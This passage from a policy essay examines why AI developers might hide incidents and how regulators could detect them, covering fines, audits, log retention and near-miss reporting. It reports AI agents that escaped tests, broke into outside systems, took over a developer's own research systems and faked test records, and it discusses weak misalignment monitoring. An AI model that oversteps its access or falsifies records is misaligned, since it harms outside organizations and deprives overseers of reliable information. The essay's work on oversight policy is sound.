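The assumption of a constant yearly chance of discovery fits some violations better than others. Honda left claims out of its reports every quarter for eleven years, and each new omission gave someone another opportunity to notice. For a single incident at an AI developer, the chance of discovery may be highest in the first few weeks and negligible after a year or two, because logs expire, staff leave and memories fade.

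### Lawsuits and lost reputation

A company that is caught can lose more than the statutory fine. Cruise's penalties for misleading regulators came to about $2.1 million, and California also suspended its driverless permits. A victim's lawyers can use evidence of concealment to ask for punitive damages. Customers, business partners and regulators may also stop believing what the company tells them.

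Share prices provide some evidence of how large these losses can be. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier estimates that a company loses about 25 percent of its market value when a fraud is discovered, while an undetected fraud costs it about 11 percent. For a company worth $10 billion, the difference is $1.4 billion. Part of the 25 percent loss probably reflects investors correcting a share price that false accounts had inflated, so a company caught hiding a safety incident might lose much less.

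These costs belong in *F* only if they result from the concealment. An honest report can also lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, and avoiding those is part of the company's gain from staying silent, *g*. Laws that keep incident reports confidential may therefore encourage reporting by reducing the damage a report does to the company.

If the chance of detection is 10 percent, being caught would have to cost a developer more than $200 million to deter a violation that gains it $20 million. California's fine would be at most $1 million, so lawsuits, lost business and other consequences would have to make up the remaining $199 million. A famous developer could face losses that large after a serious accident, but they are much less likely after an incident that injured nobody, because there may be no victim to sue.

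### Spending money on concealment

A company can lower *p*, which the simple model treats as something the authorities control. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) found that when offenders can pay to reduce their chance of being caught, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one, because their efforts to avoid detection have costs too.

Suppose the developer in the example could cut its detection probability from 10 percent to 1 percent by spending $5 million on concealment. Under a $1 million maximum penalty, this would reduce the expected penalty by only $90,000, so the company would not spend the money. Under a $900 million penalty, the company would report the incident if it could not conceal anything, because the expected penalty of $90 million exceeds its $20 million gain from not reporting. With concealment, the expected penalty falls to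 $9 million. Adding the $5 million spent on concealment brings the total to $14 million, which is less than the $20 million gain, so not reporting would again be profitable.

Companies can avoid detection by ordinary means. They can keep discussions off written channels, route an inquiry through lawyers so that its findings are privileged, or delete logs on a short schedule. Each can have an innocent purpose, which makes it hard to punish. *Endogenous Inspectability* (Heyes, 1994) refers to "extensive anecdotal evidence" that companies have made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. That evidence shows the practice exists, but not how common it is or how strongly larger fines affect it.

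Higher fines can even make an offense worse. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) modeled cartels that spend more on avoiding detection as fines rise. In their model, a higher fine can lead a cartel to raise its prices further instead of giving up, but only if the authorities also offer reduced penalties to cartel members that confess. This is a theoretical result about price-fixing, and nobody has shown that it applies to incident reporting.

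Malik's argument supports combining a fine above $1 million with separate penalties for destroying records or lying to investigators, so that concealment itself is punished more heavily. It does not justify a $1 million maximum, because the example company can afford a fine of that size and so has no need to hide anything.

### Reasons not to look

Concealing an incident is risky because somebody at the company knows the truth. If the duty to report starts only when the company discovers an incident, not finding out is safer for the company than concealing what it knows.

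A larger fine for silence can make this problem worse. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a thorough search of its logs would reveal a reportable incident. With a $1 million maximum fine and a 10 percent chance of detection, it would stay silent about an incident it found, at an average cost of $100,000. The search would therefore have an expected legal cost of $20,000. With a $900 million fine, the developer would report the incident and give up the $20 million, which raises the expected cost of the search to $4 million. If the law does not penalize ignorance, the developer can avoid that cost by not searching.

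Developers do have good reasons to search for incidents. An agent that has broken out of a test may damage the company's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did, and engineers cannot fix a problem they don't know about. But these are reasons to learn how to stop the behavior, which a company can often do without establishing whether anyone outside was harmed. It may also search for only some kinds of incidents, as the hospitals did when they defined harm narrowly.

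Lawmakers can weaken the incentive not to look for incidents by counting the reporting deadline from when a company should have known about one, as US law does for vehicle defects. The company then can't defend itself just by saying that nobody looked. The authority must still show what a reasonable search would have found, which is difficult if the company never kept the data.

### Why many companies comply anyway

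Becker's model seems to predict more lawbreaking than there is. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 14 percent. If two-thirds of fraud stays hidden, many of the other 90 percent could presumably commit fraud without being caught but don't try.

Some cartels never form because their potential members fear punishment. Davies and Ormosi estimate that authorities detect at most one-sixth of the potential harm from cartels, but that deterrence prevents at least twice as much harm as authorities remove by catching them. Nobody can observe a cartel that never formed, so such estimates depend heavily on assumptions.

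In *Does enforcement deter cartels?*, Bos, Davies and colleagues compared illegal cartels with historical cartels that had been legal. The illegal cartels charged extremely small or extremely large markups less often. The researchers call this the "first tentative confirmation of effective deterrence".

Companies also comply for reasons that have little to do with fines. Becker allowed for this by including willingness to break the law as a separate factor, which education, for example, might reduce. Many employees would refuse to file a false report whatever the odds of detection, and a company that deals with the same regulator for decades benefits from being believed. Hospitals in the inspector general's study told outside bodies about seven of the 79 recorded events that the rules did not require them to report.

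But goodwill did not produce reliable compliance. The same hospitals failed to report ten of the 15 events they were required to report, and Dyck and his colleagues estimate that 41 percent of large companies misstate their finances in an average year, excluding clerical errors. The rate for securities fraud is much lower, perhaps partly because investors can sue and executives can go to prison.

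The deterrence evidence also comes from areas of law with much larger penalties than California's. American and European authorities can fine a cartel hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a modest chance of detection makes the expected penalty large. Their success in deterring cartels does not show that a small chance of paying $1 million would deter a frontier developer. If developers in California report incidents reliably, it will mostly be because of their own standards, their staff, and what they expect customers and courts to do if the truth comes out.

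## Ways for a regulator to look inside an AI developer

When AI agents take over a developer's own systems or fake the record of a test, the evidence is in the developer's logs. Unless a victim reports the incident or someone leaks it, a regulator has to get the information from the company. The EU can already demand it. California mostly waits for developers to report it, although lawmakers there proposed much stronger rules in December 2026.

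| Method | What it could reveal | Who holds the evidence | Main cost | In law today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | dangers the developer has looked for | developer, which writes the summary | little for either side | yes, in California |
| Reports from the public | effects outside the company | victims and witnesses | staff to sort the reports | yes, in California, but the state need not read them |
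| Information requests and model evaluations | whatever the regulator thinks to ask about | developer, until it answers | expert staff, legal disputes | yes, in the EU |
| Outside audits | whether a company does what it says | developer, which lets the auditor in | scarce specialists, risk of leaks | Illinois from 2028; proposed in California |
| Rules on keeping logs | old incidents that nobody noticed | developer | storage and data protection | not in the three state laws |
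| Near-miss reports | failures that happened to cause no harm | developer | sorting trivial cases | barely: only California-style deception reports |

### Quarterly summaries in California

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The clause, quoted on the Cal OES reporting page, requires these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing.

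Asking about internal use makes sense, since an unreleased research model did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face attack. But the summaries cover risk assessments rather than events, so a developer could summarize its assessment accurately without mentioning that an agent had escaped from a test. The clause also sets no minimum standard for the assessment.

Arnold and Llerena nevertheless favor regular reports. They cite METR's argument that a fixed schedule saves time and removes the temptation to rush an assessment just before a product launch. They are more concerned that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use. A state agency that received a worrying summary might lack both the expertise to interpret it and permission to show it to someone who could.

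*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind SB 53. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what the companies say. So far California has relied on trust much more than verification, because the emergency office cannot demand records. The report concludes that the state must build its capacity for outside assessment and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

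### Reports from the public

Anyone can use the same California portal to report an incident. In the spring of 2026, the German wiki's moderator and the security team at RubyGems both had evidence of OpenAI's agents but didn't know whose agents they were. Neither had an obvious reason to write to an emergency office in California. If both had, someone comparing the two reports might have noticed the references to OpenAI in the usernames and package names.

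Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries. They argue that an authority should collect reports from many kinds of people when knowledge of incidents is scattered. Their main example is pesticides, where farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories and hospitals all see different parts of the harm and all contribute to the reporting system.

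They also found that who receives reports affects what people will report. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, but agencies without the power to punish are better placed to run voluntary ones because people trust them more. The US aviation regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity and some protection from liability.

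California's emergency office receives mandatory reports but lacks a regulator's power to investigate them. It also cannot reassure developers the way NASA reassures the people who report to it, because the Attorney General can sue developers under the same law.

Public reports would matter more for incidents that no frontier developer can see. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm. The developer of such a model would have no logs of the attack, so requiring developers to report incidents would not produce a report of it.

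### The EU AI Office's requests

In October 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules for the most powerful models. It had sent providers around the world requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

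Virkkunen did not name the companies. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them and had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office had judged those documents insufficient. A company can choose how much to disclose voluntarily, but under the AI Act a provider can also be fined for ignoring a formal request or giving a misleading answer.

The AI Office may also evaluate a model itself, which would show what the model can do. Officials would still need the developer's logs to learn what the model did in an earlier test.

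Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office's requests can cover the incidents that prompted them. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' agents broke into other organizations during tests. If the exemption applies, the AI Office cannot ask about the period when developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

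The Commission has good arguments against such a broad reading. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was already on sale. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI could answer that it never meant the test to leave its own network. The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to address risks that stem from their development, which would make little sense if the AI Office could not ask about development.

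Even if the Commission wins, what a request uncovers depends on what it asks. The AI Office sent these requests after the break-ins had become public, so they do not show that it can discover an incident that is not already public. A broad, routine question would be better for that, such as asking developers every quarter to list all cases in which a model gained access that its developer had not authorized. California's Attorney General got a count of such cases from OpenAI, but only after the Hugging Face attack.

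### What METR saw at Anthropic

An auditor can examine a company's evidence without knowing in advance what is wrong. Anthropic has let METR do this in several ways, and these reviews are the best available test of what outside access can achieve.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its models. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. METR received the internal version, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed its argument. The reviewers worked only from that document and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

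METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also concluded from examples left out of the public version that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

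That last finding is the most useful for a regulator. People who read only the public report would have had too favorable a view of the monitoring, with no way to know it. Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026) does disclose important uncertainties, such as that its models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, but readers learn much less from a general caveat than from an example of a failure.

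The review also shows that an auditor can establish little from a document the company wrote. METR could judge whether the evidence in the report supported the conclusion, but it could not discover an incident that Anthropic had missed or omitted.

On October 15 Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. Six METR staff would get work computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The headline says Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis.

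Even without a veto, a developer can keep evidence from the public. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a high-access study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though METR was free to give its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

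Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. This is a fair reason to withhold evidence from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep secrets. A law could let the company redact the published version while the auditor sends the full one to the state.

### Making audits compulsory

All this access depended on Anthropic's consent, and a company with something to hide can refuse to take part. In an earlier METR pilot, the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide findings, but METR still warned in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine after the Hugging Face attack.

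Illinois has made audits compulsory from 2028, and California has begun to regulate the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November, compulsory oversight of developers was still a recommendation in California. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which the governor's office published that month, called for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use.

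Lawmakers are still learning about the known pitfalls of compulsory audits, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Arthur Andersen's audits did not prevent the scandal at Enron. An auditor that depends on a developer for fees or future access has a reason to be lenient.

Few people can do this work, and AI companies also want to hire them. If five developers each needed a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, that would take 30 specialists. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to California's emergency office, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but they make it harder to find an auditor with no ties to the industry.

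### Keeping the logs

An audit or an information request is of little use if the developer has deleted the evidence. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep or what investigation should follow.

Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how valuable old logs can be. After the Hugging Face attack became public, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and disclosed them on July 30. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

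Anthropic noticed in August, while assembling material for METR, that the scan had missed some transcripts. In those transcripts it found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

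The fourth break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it might never have known. Preparing evidence for an outsider also led the company to find a mistake that its own review had missed, before the outsider had read anything.

One weakness of the search is that Anthropic designed the filter and used its own model for the review. A regulator could check the result with little effort by asking for a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the filter excluded. If a few thousand of them contained nothing serious, serious incidents would have to be rare among the rest, though a sample of that size could easily miss a handful.

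Governments can also create their own logs by testing models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, so the government did not have to rely on Anthropic to discover what had happened. However, such tests cover only what a government chooses to try, and developers run far more tests than any institute could.

### Near misses

Wei and Heim describe four stages of an incident. A hazard is a flaw in a system. It becomes a "situation" when the system meets conditions in which the flaw matters. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that causes harm. In Anthropic's tests, the setup error was a hazard, and running Claude with that error was a situation. If Claude had attacked an outside computer and failed to get in, that would have been a near miss.

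SB 53 mostly covers the last stage. It would not normally require Anthropic to report the safeguard failure described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report.

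Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are likely to change what the government believes about the risks. These include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers would have to report thefts of models and losses of control even if nobody was harmed. They could send a brief notice first and a fuller account after dealing with the emergency.

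They also list questions that a full account should answer, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. To answer the last question honestly, OpenAI would have had to disclose the alerts of May and June.

### Objections to wider reporting

Developers and their critics worry that a low threshold would overwhelm the authority with trivial reports. An agent trying a blocked web address could count as a near miss, and a large developer might record thousands of these a day. Arnold and Llerena argue that a state can use a wide definition if each report is short, and require longer forms only for a narrow group of serious events. NHTSA's experience with early-warning totals supports keeping the wide category simple.

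A second worry is that the rules would penalize companies that monitor well. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four break-ins, which it announced. A developer that kept no transcripts would have had none to announce and might have looked safer. SB 53 does not fine a company for having an incident, but reporting one can still lead to lawsuits.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. This would encourage candor but rule out cross-checks like the one that exposed Honda. It would be better for companies to submit identified reports to the authority, which would publish only combined figures, as California already plans to do.

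Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports. They suggest that a government may need separate systems. Near misses could go to a body that cannot punish anyone, like NASA, and harmful incidents to a regulator. But the developer would decide which body to tell, and it would have a strong incentive to call a harmful incident a near miss.

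Security is a more serious objection than trade secrets, because a confidential channel can protect a trade secret fairly well. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help others attack the same software. Wei and Heim accept that sharing information about vulnerabilities is risky, though they consider sharing information about safety hazards essential for learning. An authority can reduce the risk by publishing details only after the software's maker has fixed the flaw. But a government database of unreleased models' failures would attract spies, and a small state office may not be able to protect it.

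### Proposals to change SB 53

On August 21, 2026, a month after it admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had declined to support the bill until the governor signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

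The word "could" would bring in some near misses, which improves on the present law. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify, and the attempt to steal access keys at RubyGems probably would too. But the definition leaves out the German wiki case, because there was no confidential information to take. It also leaves out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research systems, because no third party was involved, even though outsiders are least likely to discover internal failures like this.

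California was then in the last days of its legislative session. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the amendment failed. Officials could not widen the definition themselves, because the final version of SB 53 had dropped a power for the Attorney General to make rules, as *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, explains.

On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. Alongside it, the company released six reports of unexpected or concerning model behavior from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for raising safety issues. That could help warnings from on-call staff reach senior leaders.

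OpenAI wrote the framework's criteria and can change them. California alleges 80 or more losses of control, and outsiders cannot check how many of them OpenAI should have disclosed under the framework.

On December 7, California lawmaker Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which goes well beyond OpenAI's request. The bill would place independent evaluators inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). It would also revise the rules on critical safety incidents, strengthen enforcement, and lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 computing operations, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), a commentary that strongly supports the bill. The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, and the Attorney General, who is suing OpenAI, is a sponsor.

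An evaluator with access to OpenAI's internal alerts might have learned on June 27 that agents were scanning the company's network, two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. That could have helped the state only if the evaluator was free to pass on the alert without OpenAI's approval and someone in the government was able to act on it.
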